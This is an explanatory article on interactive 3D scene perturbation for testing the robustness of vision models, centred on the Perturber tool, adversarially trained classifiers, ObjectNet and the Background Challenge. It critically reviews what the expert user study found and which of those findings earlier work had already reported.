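# Interactive scene perturbation: finding unknown robustness failures in vision models by changing 3D scenes

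## What is interactive scene perturbation, and what is it meant to find?

Interactive scene perturbation is a way of testing computer vision models in which a person changes part of a 3D scene, such as the viewpoint, the lighting or the surface of an object, and watches how the model's output changes. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presented Perturber, a web application for this kind of testing. The paper's first example is a 3D model of a dog. When the user removes the dog's texture, leaving a smooth surface, a standard image classifier's prediction changes from a breed of dog to "piggy bank". A second version of the same classifier, trained differently, predicts "Siberian husky".

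The dog's shape and pose and the camera stayed the same, so the texture must have caused the change in the model's answer. Tools like Perturber are meant to find such cases, especially ones nobody had thought to look for.

### From a 3D scene to a prediction

An image classifier is a function, f, that takes an image and returns a probability for each class it has learned. The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Most classifiers in this field learned their classes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Sietzen and colleagues count 90 dog breeds among those categories. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the prediction matches the label. Inception-v3, a widely used classifier of the late 2010s, has an accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet.

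A renderer is the software that turns a 3D scene into a picture. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, treat it as a second function, R, whose input is a set of scene parameters, φ. They divide φ into five parts:

- the mesh vertices, which are the corner points of the small triangles that make up an object's surface
- the texture images wrapped around that surface
- the background image
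- the camera settings
- the lighting

The classifier's output for a scene is then f(R(φ)). A scene perturbation replaces φ with a slightly different φ′, and the tester compares f(R(φ)) with f(R(φ′)). In the piggy bank case, only the texture differs. Alcorn and colleagues changed only the object's pose, which is described by three numbers for rotation and three for position. They found that Inception-v3 correctly labels a school bus seen from the front but mislabels it when it is flipped over or very close to the camera.

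Sietzen and colleagues say the main advantage of a synthetic scene is that its factors can be varied separately. Photographing a real dog on a lawn and then in a street changes the background, but also the light and almost certainly the dog's pose. A renderer can change the background alone or together with one other chosen factor, which matters because some failures occur only when two factors combine. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), which presents a framework for testing vision models on rendered scenes, describes a classifier that was generally very accurate on an orange at double zoom but failed at that zoom against one well-lit mountain background. Testing zoom and background separately would have missed this failure.

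### Robustness failures and adversarial examples

A robustness failure is a wrong output caused by a change that should not alter the right answer. Someone has to judge which changes should not matter. A bus turned upside down is still a bus. The untextured dog is a little less clear, because ImageNet has no class for a dog figurine and a smooth white dog no longer shows which breed it is. Any breed would be a defensible answer, but "piggy bank" is a failure because it is not a dog. Some perturbations leave no right answer, such as morphing a dog halfway into a cat. A change of output then reveals something about the model, but we cannot call it an error.

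The literature uses "robustness" broadly. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, covers shifts in the kind of image a model receives, noisy or distorted inputs, and adversarial perturbations. An adversarial example is an ordinary image x plus a faint pattern δ, which an attacker computes so that the classifier gets x + δ wrong while a person sees no difference. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, note that such patterns can push a model's accuracy to zero. The most popular defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the program first looks for the most damaging δ within a size limit ε, and then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the error on the altered image:

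minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label. The second classifier in the dog example was trained this way. The limit ε applies to pixel values, and the formula contains no term for viewpoint, background or light. A model can therefore resist every small δ and still fail when an object turns, because turning the object changes many pixels by a large amount. A pixel-level attack also has far more values to adjust, with 150,528 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels compared with six for a pose. Alcorn and colleagues call a misclassified pose an "adversarial pose", though it involves no pixel-level attack.

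### Three meanings of "unknown"

Sietzen and colleagues ran case studies to see whether Perturber could help experts discover "unknown threats to robustness". The phrase can mean at least three things, which require very different evidence.

A failure may be unknown only to the user. Someone who changes the dog's texture may learn that the classifier depends heavily on it, but Geirhos and colleagues had already reported that dependence in 2019. Discoveries like this show that a tool is useful for teaching, but they add nothing to what the field knows.

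A failure may be unknown in the sense that no publication has described it. Sietzen and colleagues make this claim, "to the best of our knowledge", about the sensitivity of adversarially trained models to background changes and to rotation of the main object. Only a search of earlier work can support such a claim, and one overlooked paper can disprove it.

In the most demanding sense, an unknown failure is one that no existing test would have exposed. The background weakness does not meet this standard, because anyone could have found it by running an adversarially trained model on the Background Challenge, a set of images that Xiao and colleagues released in 2020. Sietzen and colleagues used that set to confirm what their users had seen. The rotation weakness comes closer, because Sietzen and colleagues rendered new images for it, although a photographic test with varied rotations already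 existed by then.

For an auditor, an unknown failure is best understood as a systematic failure not already described by the model's builders or in published tests. To be systematic, the error must recur across a describable range of scenes, not just in a single odd picture.

### What a fixed set of images can show

The usual alternative is a static benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images on which every model gets a score. Its large advantages are that everyone uses the same images, anyone can repeat the measurement, and scores from different years are comparable if the scoring rules stay the same. But a benchmark measures only the variation its makers put into it. ImageNet's photographs come from the web, largely from pictures that people wanted to share, so chairs mostly stand upright in rooms where chairs belong. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a recent simulator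 for vision research, makes the same criticism of standard datasets in general, that they cover only a narrow part of the range of real-world scenes. And when a model fails on a web photograph, the cause could be the angle, the light, the clutter or the particular object.

A fixed set can avoid these problems. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built one, *ObjectNet*, that controls some of the factors. They paid crowdworkers to photograph objects at home, and a phone interface showed each worker which of four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 object rotations to use. The settings were random, which breaks the link between an object and its typical surroundings. The team kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet.

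Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40–45 percentage points lower on those 113 classes in ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. The survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the drop in percentage points, and the other scores support that reading. One of the six, ResNet-152, scored 29% on ObjectNet, so a relative drop would put its ImageNet score at about 50%, but even the much smaller ResNet-18 reaches 69.8% there. Seven human annotators did far better than any of the classifiers, averaging around 95% in a preliminary check.

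Barbu and colleagues then compared settings within each factor, and found gaps between the best and worst of about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures probably overstate the effects, because the team ranked the settings separately within each class before averaging, and a class has only about 40 photographs per background. With samples that small, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly ten points between the best and worst of four backgrounds. The overall drop does not depend on this ranking.

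Unlike a renderer, ObjectNet also doesn't show the same mug with only the background replaced. Each photograph shows one object in one setting, so the dataset yields only average accuracies per condition. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, but the average class has about 160 photographs, so most combinations have none in that class. ObjectNet leaves control of lighting, clutter and occlusion to future versions. Workers could not damage or permanently alter objects, which rules out changes such as removing an object's texture.

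### Where current models stand on ObjectNet

In 2019 Barbu and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was closing, but it has since narrowed a great deal. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model scores 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet, against 85.4% on ImageNet. On all 313 ObjectNet classes the model scores 79.0%. These results are zero-shot, meaning that the model matches each image to the written names of the classes without training on ImageNet's labels. The 2019 classifiers were trained on ImageNet directly, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable.

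*DINOv3* (2025) comes closer to the older procedure. It keeps large pretrained models unchanged and uses ImageNet's photographs to train a simple classifier on top of each.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ObjectNet accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder (largest) | 89.3 | 80.2 | 9.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 9.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 78.6 | 10.5 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 66.4 | 20.9 |
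| Franca | 84.8 | 54.5 | 30.3 |

The largest Perception Encoder has no deficit on ObjectNet under one procedure and a nine-point deficit under the other. Scoring may explain some of this difference, since evaluations vary in the number of classes and the rules for accepting a label. But a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs may plausibly also relearn their biases. The lower rows matter more for testing, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 are about one point apart on ImageNet but almost 13 apart on ObjectNet, a gap that can't be seen from their ImageNet scores.

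A model can even improve on one test while getting worse on the other. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports results from further training a small version of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.6%, while its ObjectNet accuracy fell from 54.7% to 51.0%.

ObjectNet is still in regular use. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which keeps about 18,500 photographs from the classes shared with ImageNet and accepts any ImageNet label that fits the object. But fixed tests become less useful as models improve. Current models average close to 60% or more on ImageNet-C, an older set of artificially distorted photographs, and *LAION-C* (2025) argues that that set may no longer be hard enough to test them rigorously. *LAION-C* proposes a new, harder fixed set. With a renderer,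 testers can instead keep making scenes that no model has been trained or tested on.

### Who or what chooses the scenes

A renderer can produce far more scenes than anyone could examine, so every test needs a way to choose among them. In Perturber, a person chooses by moving sliders and following up on whatever looks strange. The person can notice a failure without having defined it beforehand, and can judge on the spot whether the object is still recognisable. However, a session covers few scenes, and another user would look at different ones.

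A search program uses a rule, called a search policy, to pick the next scene instead of having a person move a slider. It can try thousands of scenes, but it needs a number to increase or decrease. Alcorn and colleagues' program looks for the pose that gives a chosen wrong class the highest probability. Ma and colleagues' program moves the camera around an object to make a model outline the object as badly as possible.

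With a fixed list, the tester chooses every scene in advance, such as every combination of ten angles and five backgrounds, and renders them all. This gives a failure rate over a known set of scenes, which neither free exploration nor a search for the worst case provides. ObjectNet does much the same with real objects, but chooses combinations at random.

Most of the systems mix these approaches. Alcorn and colleagues supply both search code and a graphical tool for posing objects by hand. In 3DB, the user decides which factors may vary and then picks the policy, which can be a plain grid. LychSim adds a newer option by letting language-model agents move the camera, inspect the rendered view and rearrange the objects.

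## How does Perturber turn a slider movement into a model's response?

Perturber runs entirely in the user's web browser. Whenever the user moves a slider or the camera, the browser redraws the 3D scene, runs an image classifier on the new picture and updates the display. This happens about 5 to 40 times a second, depending on the laptop and what the user wants to see.

Researchers usually test robustness far more slowly, by altering a batch of images with a script, logging the model's predictions and comparing them afterwards. The machine learning experts who advised Sietzen and colleagues said such an experiment takes several hours to set up. This method also requires a correct label for every altered image, and some alterations leave even people unsure what the image shows.

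These conversations produced four requirements for the tool. First, Perturber had to offer a wide range of changes that users could combine freely, because a tester who doesn't yet know what will break a model needs to try many different images quickly. Second, it had to show the network's hidden layers, the stages of computation between the image and the prediction, because the prediction alone shows how a model's answer changes but not why. Third, results had to appear instantly so that users could build intuition by experimenting. Fourth, it had to show a standard model side by side with a version trained to be more robust. Such training may help in general or only against the kind of change used in training, and users can get a first idea of which by applying the same change to both models.

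The demand for instant results conflicts with the others, because every additional view takes computing time. The team gave up some detail to keep the tool fast.

### From a camera movement to a prediction

Suppose a user loads the race car, one of the built-in objects, and drags the mouse to see it from another side. The drag moves a virtual camera around the car, and Three.js, a browser library for 3D graphics, draws the view from the new position. If the user has switched on effects that alter the finished picture, such as a change of hue, the graphics processor (GPU) applies them one after another. The result is a grid of pixel values.

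TensorFlow.js, a library for running neural networks in the browser, then passes these values through Inception-V1, a classifier from the mid-2010s also known as GoogLeNet. Inception-V1 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), in which each layer applies a set of small filters across the output of the previous layer. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns, such as edges in a particular direction, while some filters in later layers respond to whole objects or parts, such as dog heads or car windows. In an example from Sietzen and colleagues, the display shows neurons 412 and 418 in mixed4a, a middle layer. Both respond to patterns with a particular orientation, and their activations change strongly as the textured car turns.

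The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For each frame, Perturber lists the five highest-scoring classes, as logits or probabilities. It also shows a sample photograph of the top class, which helps when the class is unfamiliar, such as an obscure dog breed.

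Logits can show changes that are hard to see in the probabilities. If a class leads its only serious rival by 8 logits, its probability is 99.97%. If turning the car halves that lead to 4 logits, the probability only falls to 98.2%.

### What the sliders change

Perturber has more than 20 adjustable factors, which Sietzen and colleagues sort into seven groups.

| Group | What the user controls | What happens to the image |
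|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Camera angle, zoom, sideways shift, tilt | The object appears from another side, at another size, off-centre, cropped or tilted |
| Scene | Background picture, its blur and saturation; strength of lighting; strength and blur of texture | The surroundings change or fade, shading flattens, or the object's surface becomes smooth |
| Shape | Morphing between dog and cat, or fire engine and race car | The object gradually turns into the other one |
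| Colour | Hue, saturation, fading to black, a formula of the user's own | The whole picture changes colour, brightness or contrast |
| Frequency | Strength of coarse and fine detail | The picture loses its fine detail or its broad areas of light and dark |
| Spatial | Number of patches | The picture breaks into a grid of squares in random order |
| Adversarial | Target class, size limit and strength of an attack | A faint, calculated pattern covers the picture |

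Only the first three groups change the 3D scene. The other four alter the finished picture and would work equally well on a photograph, so they aren't strictly scene perturbations. Having them in the same tool is still useful because a user who finds a failure by turning the dog can immediately check whether it persists at lower contrast.

Several controls are most useful in combination. Removing the texture and lighting while fading the background reduces the dog to a silhouette, leaving the classifier with little except the outline. The shape group has separate controls for the object's form and texture, so a user can put a cat's fur on a dog's body. This produces a cue conflict, an image whose texture and shape suggest different classes.

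The colour group includes a text field for code in GLSL, a language for small programs that compute pixel colours on a GPU. The code takes one number, which the user sets with a slider. The default code adjusts contrast, but users can replace it with code for effects that the team never thought of.

For the frequency group, Perturber splits the image into two bands. The simplest such split blurs the image I to get a coarse version L, then subtracts L from I to get the fine detail H = I − L. The weighted sum aL + bH can then weaken one band and keep the other. Sietzen and colleagues included this control partly to let users explore a result from Yin and colleagues (2019), who found that adversarially trained networks resist changes to fine detail but are very sensitive to changes in coarse structure.

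Patch shuffling, the only spatial effect, divides the picture into a k × k grid of squares and puts them in random order. A larger k makes the squares smaller, which breaks up the arrangement of the object's parts but preserves much of its surface pattern within each square.

The adversarial group builds the kind of pixel pattern that adversarial training is meant to resist. The user chooses which model to attack, and either names a wrong class to aim for or simply suppresses the current prediction. Perturber then uses projected gradient descent, a standard method that builds up a pattern δ in small steps. Each press of a button performs one step:

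δ ← P(δ + (ε/8) · d)

Here d is the direction of change that most helps the attack, scaled to length 1, ε is the size limit, and P shrinks δ if it exceeds that limit. A pattern therefore needs at least eight presses to reach full size. The user can define size as the largest change to any one pixel value (the L∞ norm) or as the square root of the sum of all squared changes (the L2 norm).

This is the only group that doesn't respond instantly. The first step takes around 10 seconds even on a powerful home computer, because the browser has to compute the gradient function for the current picture. Once the pattern exists, the user can fade it in and out with a slider and watch the predictions change live. But the pattern is specific to that picture, so it may lose its effect if the user then turns the object.

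### Changing factors one at a time or together

Because Perturber stores each scene setting as a separate number, a user can change one alone or several together, and can test whether two factors interact. Let s(a, b) be the logit of the correct class with camera angle a and background b. A tester renders the original scene, the scene with a new angle a′, the scene with a new background b′, and the scene with both, and then calculates:

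interaction = s(a′, b′) − s(a′, b) − s(a, b′) + s(a, b)

A result of zero means that the two effects add up. If it is strongly negative, the combination does more harm than the sum of the two separate effects. Perturber doesn't calculate this number, so users have to judge interactions by eye. One of the experts who tried the tool found a candidate interaction this way, when tilting the dog in front of a street was enough to disrupt the adversarially trained model.

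However, one slider can change several visual factors at once. Zooming in makes the object larger, but it may also push part of the object out of the frame and hide some of the background. If the prediction changes, the user has to work out which of these caused it, perhaps by zooming again with a plain background.

The number of combinations is enormous. Twenty factors with only five settings each would give about 95 trillion different scenes.

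### What the neuron view shows

In Perturber, a neuron is one filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so its output is a grid of numbers rather than a single value. For each neuron on display, the user sees a feature visualisation, which shows what kind of pattern generally activates the neuron, and an activation map, which shows where in the current scene it is active.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the first technique as generating examples of what a network, or part of one, is looking for. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. Left to itself, this process tends to produce meaningless high-frequency patterns, so Sietzen and colleagues used a version that also applies small random shifts, rotations and changes of size. The program looks for the image x that maximises

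the average over random transformations T of a_n(T(x))

where a_n is the activation of neuron n. A pattern that works only in one exact position scores badly, while one that survives small movements scores well. The team made two versions for every neuron. One adjusts the pixels directly, which makes differences between models easier to see. The other adjusts a set of waves that add up to the image, and its results look more natural.

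Generating feature visualisations takes far too long to do while the user moves a slider. But they depend only on the network, not on the scene, so the team computed them all beforehand. It generated two images for each of 5,808 neurons in each of 25 versions of the network, or about 290,000 images in total. This took around a month on a machine with two GPUs.

Activation maps depend on the scene, and Perturber computes them live. Red marks regions that activate the neuron strongly, and blue marks regions with negative activation. The values come from the forward pass, the ordinary run through the network from image to prediction, so showing them takes little extra computation. An earlier program, the DeepVis Toolbox, displayed activations in the same way for webcam images.

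Sietzen and colleagues first tried Grad-CAM, a better-known method that highlights the parts of an image that matter for a chosen class. Grad-CAM also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works back from the output to find how strongly each activation affects it. This was too slow for live use, so the team chose activation maps instead. But an activation map doesn't show whether the neuron affected the prediction. A neuron for dog faces may activate on the dog's muzzle while other neurons determine the prediction. To establish that the neuron caused a failure, a researcher would have to change its activation directly and see whether the prediction changed.

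Users cannot look at all of Inception-V1's thousands of neurons. Instead, they choose from drop-down menus of neuron groups, which range in size from one to about 70. Many of the groups come from the Circuits project, in which researchers sorted neurons into families by what they appear to respond to. Sietzen and colleagues added groups related to dogs, cats, race cars and fire engines. If a scene change mainly affects neurons outside the selected group, the view will show little of interest, and they concede that finding a strongly affected group can take a long time.

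### Why the compared models share a starting point

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron normally makes no sense. Training usually starts from random weights, so chance largely determines which pattern each filter responds to. Neuron 412 might respond to stripes in one network and fur in another.

Sietzen and colleagues therefore produced both of their robust models by fine-tuning, which means they continued training the standard model on different images. They trained one version on adversarial examples and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which software has redrawn the photographs in various painting styles. The restyling makes the original textures unreliable, which should push a network to rely more on shape. Because both versions start from the standard model's weights, a neuron has a good chance of keeping roughly the same role in all three models.

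A neuron may not respond to the same thing in all three models, because the team froze no layers when it trained the adversarial version for about 50,000 further steps and the stylised one for about 90,000. The feature visualisations of neuron 222 in mixed4a, for example, look noticeably different in the three models. If two models' activation maps differ, the neuron may now respond to something else, which users can check by comparing the feature visualisations. They can also step through saved stages of the training, 17 for the adversarial version and seven for the stylised one, to see when a neuron began to change.

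Accuracy also complicates the comparison. The team stopped training each version at a top-5 training error of about 0.5. If that figure is a fraction, the correct class was missing from the model's five best guesses for about half of the training images. Those images were deliberately difficult, so accuracy on ordinary photographs may be much higher. Still, one of these models could do worse than the standard model on a rendered scene because it is a weaker classifier overall, not because it is especially sensitive to the change.

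### Speed, objects and availability

The team measured Perturber's frame rate on two laptops while the camera continuously circled an object. *Visual Analytics for Convolutional Neural Network Robustness* (Sietzen, 2022), a poster about the same project, reports a range from 5 frames per second on a 2018 MacBook Pro, when comparing the predictions of two models, to more than 40 on a gaming notebook, when showing only the activations of one.

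At five frames a second, users can see a trend but will not catch every failure. A user who swings the camera halfway round the object in three seconds would see 15 pictures, 12 degrees apart, and could miss an error that occurs only within a narrow range of angles. Users can avoid this by moving the camera more slowly, but they may not think to do so. Listing the predictions slows Perturber down more than showing four live activation maps, probably because computing the class scores requires running every layer of the network. Users with slower machines can switch views off, though the experts who tried the tool relied mainly on the predictions.

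Perturber has four built-in objects, a dog, a cat, a fire engine and a race car. The team chose the dog as the main object because ImageNet contains so many breeds that Inception-V1 has many neurons for snouts, fur and ears, which gives the neuron view plenty to show. But this choice also makes the predictions harder to interpret, because the top answer can switch among 90 breeds without any serious failure. Users can check whether an observation holds for other objects by trying the vehicles, which have very different features, or by uploading their own 3D models.

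Adding another network is harder. In principle Perturber can work with any CNN, but the 2021 version supports only models based on Inception-V1. Computing the feature visualisations for one more version of that network would take over a day at the rate the team reported.

Perturber does all its computation on the user's machine, so keeping it online only requires hosting its files. TU Wien's page for the paper by Sietzen and colleagues still links to the tool, though it may no longer work.

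### The posing tool from *Strike (with) a Pose*

The graphical tool that Alcorn and colleagues released with their paper has a narrower purpose. The user installs a Python program and turns or moves a single object by hand until the model gets it wrong. A live mode updates the predictions continuously, but it can lag considerably without a powerful GPU. Pressing a key turns off the object's texture, mainly so the user can check that the surface is lit properly. The tool has no feature visualisations or side-by-side comparison of models. Zhitao Gong, one of the paper's authors, also made a browser version.

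Alcorn and colleagues' tool gives users more choice than Perturber about which model to test. It comes with an image classifier, an object detector, an image captioner and a class activation mapper, which marks the regions of the image that count towards a class. Users can connect another model by writing five short functions, and can add objects and backgrounds by editing a settings file. The supplied object is a jeep, which Alcorn and colleagues point out doesn't meet the standard of realism they set in their paper. They could not include the school bus because its 3D model is proprietary.

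Alcorn and colleagues also used the tool in their own research to check how realistic their renders were. They took photographs from the internet, erased the object from each one and used the tool to place a rendered object in the same pose on the remaining background. They made 60 of these photograph-render pairs, two for each of the 30 objects in their main experiments.

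## What did experts find with Perturber, and was it unknown?

Five machine learning researchers tried Perturber, and their main discoveries were about the adversarially trained model. It resisted pixel-level attacks much better than the standard model, but several of the researchers found that turning the object or changing the background easily disrupted its predictions. Sietzen and colleagues followed up both observations on another network and reported them as new. Another team's later work largely supports the finding about backgrounds. The evidence on rotation is weaker, and researchers had already published a closely related result.

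### How the sessions ran

The participants were four PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher, all of whom worked on interpreting models or making them more robust. Four of the five joined individual video calls of about an hour. The other explored the tool alone and sent a written report.

Each call began with a discussion of the participant's research interests and a short demonstration of Perturber. The participant then explored freely while thinking aloud. The organisers asked participants to say what they were about to try and how they expected the network to respond, so some of their wrong expectations are on record. The paper's first and last authors watched the shared screen and helped when someone couldn't find a control.

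Three of the five participants are co-authors of the paper, so the group was not independent of the project. Two of them had helped design Perturber before the session, and the third joined the design work afterwards. Sietzen and colleagues point out that co-authorship is common in this kind of design study. The other two participants were Robert Geirhos, who led the 2019 study of texture dependence that also produced Stylized-ImageNet, and Roland Zimmermann. The five knew far more than most users about how image classifiers fail, and people vary a lot in how they explore.

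The study also had no comparison condition in which people examined the same models with other tools, such as a script or a folder of photographs. The sessions therefore can't show that Perturber helped people find failures they would otherwise have missed, or find them faster.

### What the participants saw

One participant summed up the approach as "How can I break a model?" The most interesting observations came from moving or turning the object, changing the background, doing both together, and morphing one object into another.

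| Observation | Participants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The adversarially trained model is surprisingly sensitive to geometric changes such as zoom and rotation | 3 | A rotation test on another network |
| The adversarially trained model is very sensitive to the background | 2 | The Background Challenge on another network |
| Tilting the dog in front of a street disrupts the adversarially trained model | 1 | No test of the combination |
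| The standard model's prediction sometimes changes rapidly as the dog slides sideways | 1 | No further test |
| Pixel-level attacks affect only the standard model | 1 | Already well known |
| The model trained on Stylized-ImageNet should be more sensitive to blur than the standard model | 1 (an expectation) | Not confirmed in the chosen scene |

The blur result shows that participants didn't simply see what they expected. But it comes from a single scene, so it doesn't rule out a difference in other scenes.

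Some of the other observations look weaker than their descriptions suggest. In the published example of background sensitivity, the adversarially trained model gives the race car's class, "racer", a probability of 11% in front of grass and 7% in front of plain green. This is a drop of more than a third, but a shift of only about half a unit in the log-odds. The claim that attacks affect only the standard model is also slightly too strong. When the fire engine was attacked with "badger" as the target, the probability of the correct class fell in both models, to 0.1% in the standard one and 6% in the adversarially trained one. Some of the standard model's animal neurons became more active during the attack, while those in the adversarially trained model hardly changed.

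Participants found the feature visualisations useful for seeing how the models differed, and described those of the adversarially trained model as more "intuitive" or "cartoonish". One participant found the visualisations hard to interpret and suggested adding photographs that strongly activate each neuron.

### Testing the background observation on photographs

To test whether the observations applied beyond Inception-V1, Sietzen and colleagues compared a standard version of ResNet-50, another CNN, with an adversarially trained one. Anyone could download both versions.

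For backgrounds, they used the Background Challenge from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). Xiao and colleagues sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, insect, vehicle and fish, then cut objects out of the photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They call the challenge's backgrounds adversarial because these are the ones that mislead a model, although they contain no calculated pixel pattern. One background from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the model name the background's class instead of the object's.

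On this test the standard ResNet-50 scored 22.3% and the adversarially trained one 12.3%. Guessing among nine classes gives 11.1%, so the adversarially trained model did barely better than chance. This agrees with what the two participants saw, and it holds for a different network and for real photographs, although they were cut and pasted. The backgrounds were worst-case, however, so the scores don't measure how often an ordinary street or lawn would mislead either model.

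The two models also differ in ordinary accuracy, because adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered photographs. For a similar pair, Moayeri and colleagues list ImageNet accuracies of 75.8% for a standard ResNet-50 and 62.8% for one trained against attacks with an L2 limit of 3. (Sietzen and colleagues give their model's limit as 3/255, which is probably a slip for 3. An L2 limit of 3/255 is about 20 times smaller than the weakest that Moayeri and colleagues used, and would probably have little effect.) If the Background Challenge score fell in proportion to ordinary accuracy, the adversarially trained model would score about 18.5%, but it scored well below that.

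But it may be wrong to expect a proportional fall. Xiao and colleagues also measured each model's background gap, which is its accuracy when the new background comes from the object's own class minus its accuracy when it comes from a random class. The gap was 6.0 points for a standard ResNet-50 with 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet, and 13.6 points for a small standard MobileNet with 67.9% accuracy. So less accurate models may depend more on backgrounds even without adversarial training. A fairer test would have compared the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a standard network of about the same accuracy.

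### The rotation test and its fluctuation score

For rotation, Sietzen and colleagues rendered new images of Perturber's four built-in objects. They placed the camera at seven angles around each object, from −70° to 70°, at each of two heights and two distances. This gave 28 views per object, or 112 in all.

For each combination of height and distance, they took the view at −23.3° as a reference. They noted the reference view's ten highest-scoring classes, then measured how far the logits of those classes moved in the other views. The fluctuation score is

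f = Σ_v ‖l* − l_v‖ / s

where l* holds the ten logits in the reference view, l_v holds the logits of the same ten classes in view v, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The divisor s is the standard deviation of all 1,000 logits in the reference view. Without it, a network whose logits are simply larger overall would get a higher score.

Suppose we track three classes instead of ten, and the reference logits are (14, 10, 9) with s = 2.5. In one rotated view the logits are (11, 6, 9). The differences are 3, 4 and 0, so the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. In another view the logits are (8, 10, 1). The differences are 6, 0 and 8, so the distance is 10. The fluctuation score for these two views is (5 + 10) / 2.5 = 6.

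In the second view, the top class has changed from the first class to the second, which may well be an error. But if the logits had been (20, 10, 1), the distance would also have been 10, even though the model would have become more confident in its original answer. The score measures how much the output changes, not how often it is wrong. This is a particular problem for the dog, because much of the change could be among breeds.

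The adversarially trained model had considerably higher scores on three of the four objects. Sietzen and colleagues conclude only that such a model "can be" more vulnerable to rotation, which is about as much as four objects can support. If the two models were equally stable and chance decided which scored higher on each object, the adversarially trained one would score higher on at least three of the four 31% of the time. The size of the differences makes chance a less likely explanation, but these are the same objects the participants had been looking at. The test therefore shows that the observation holds for another network, but not that it holds for other objects or for photographs. It also didn't cover zoom, which participants had mentioned alongside rotation, and the difference in ordinary accuracy complicates this comparison too.

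### Earlier work on rotation

Sietzen and colleagues claimed that both weaknesses were new, but they missed at least one close predecessor on rotation. In February 2020, *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* (Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam) reported that stronger adversarial training makes a network less stable when the image rotates. The Perturber paper, published in October 2021, does not cite it.

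Kamath and colleagues rotated each test image by a random angle between −θ and θ and measured the rate of invariance, which is the share of images for which the network gave the same answer before and after. They plotted this rate for θ from 0° to 180°. On both MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), networks trained against larger pixel changes had a lower rate of invariance. Some changes of answer are reasonable at large angles, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, but this applies to every network in the comparison.

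Conversely, they found that training on rotated images made networks more stable under rotation but easier to attack. On MNIST, a network trained on rotations of up to 180° lost more than half of its robustness to attacks with a pixel limit of 0.1. A network trained only on rotations of up to 60° kept more than 80% accuracy even at a limit of 0.3.

Kamath and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show that such a conflict can be unavoidable. Each example contains one weak clue to its class and many other numbers that together give a strong clue. A pixel-level attack can reverse the strong clue, and a rotation, modelled as swapping pairs of numbers, reverses it in exactly the same way half of the time. A classifier that relies on the strong clue fails under attack, while one that reads it in reverse to counter the attack fails on the unrotated half. A classifier that uses only the weak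 clue can handle both changes, but that clue limits its accuracy, so no classifier can be highly accurate in both situations. The proof applies only to data built this way and doesn't establish that the same conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

All of these experiments rotate the image itself, like turning a print on a table. Perturber's tilt control does the same, so the experiments match one of the participants' observations about the dog. Moving the camera around an object is different because it hides some surfaces and reveals others. The specific claim about viewing an object from another side may therefore have been new, but the more general idea that adversarial training can make a network less tolerant of rotation was not. As Kamath and colleagues recount, Engstrom and colleagues had also shown in 2019 that a badly chosen small rotation and shift could still fool adversarially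 trained networks. Sietzen and colleagues do cite the 2019 work.

### Earlier and later work on backgrounds

The background claim also had a precedent in the paper that supplied the test. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the background gap of a ResNet-50 and reported that one of them, adversarial training, "does not help". Only training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds clearly beat ordinary training on ImageNet.

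By June 2020, Xiao and colleagues had already measured how an adversarially trained network copes with new backgrounds. They wanted to know whether adversarial training would fix the network's dependence on backgrounds, and stopped when they saw that it didn't. The Perturber paper makes a stronger claim that they did not make, which is that adversarial training makes a network more dependent on backgrounds than standard training does. It bases this claim on one pair of networks.

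Moayeri and colleagues gave it much broader support in September 2022. They used five datasets to test 20 adversarially trained networks, and compared each with a standard network of the same size. The 20 networks covered two sizes of ResNet, two ways of limiting the attack (L2 and L∞) and five limits for each.

On the nine-class images from Xiao and colleagues, nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L∞-trained ones had a larger background gap than their standard counterparts. The ResNet-50 with the strongest L2 training lost 18.9% of its accuracy when backgrounds no longer matched, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. On this dataset, all ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones had a larger gap between accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds than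 the standard networks did.

In two other datasets, Moayeri and colleagues added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compared which hurt performance more. Stronger L2 training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object in both datasets, while L∞ training did so in only one.

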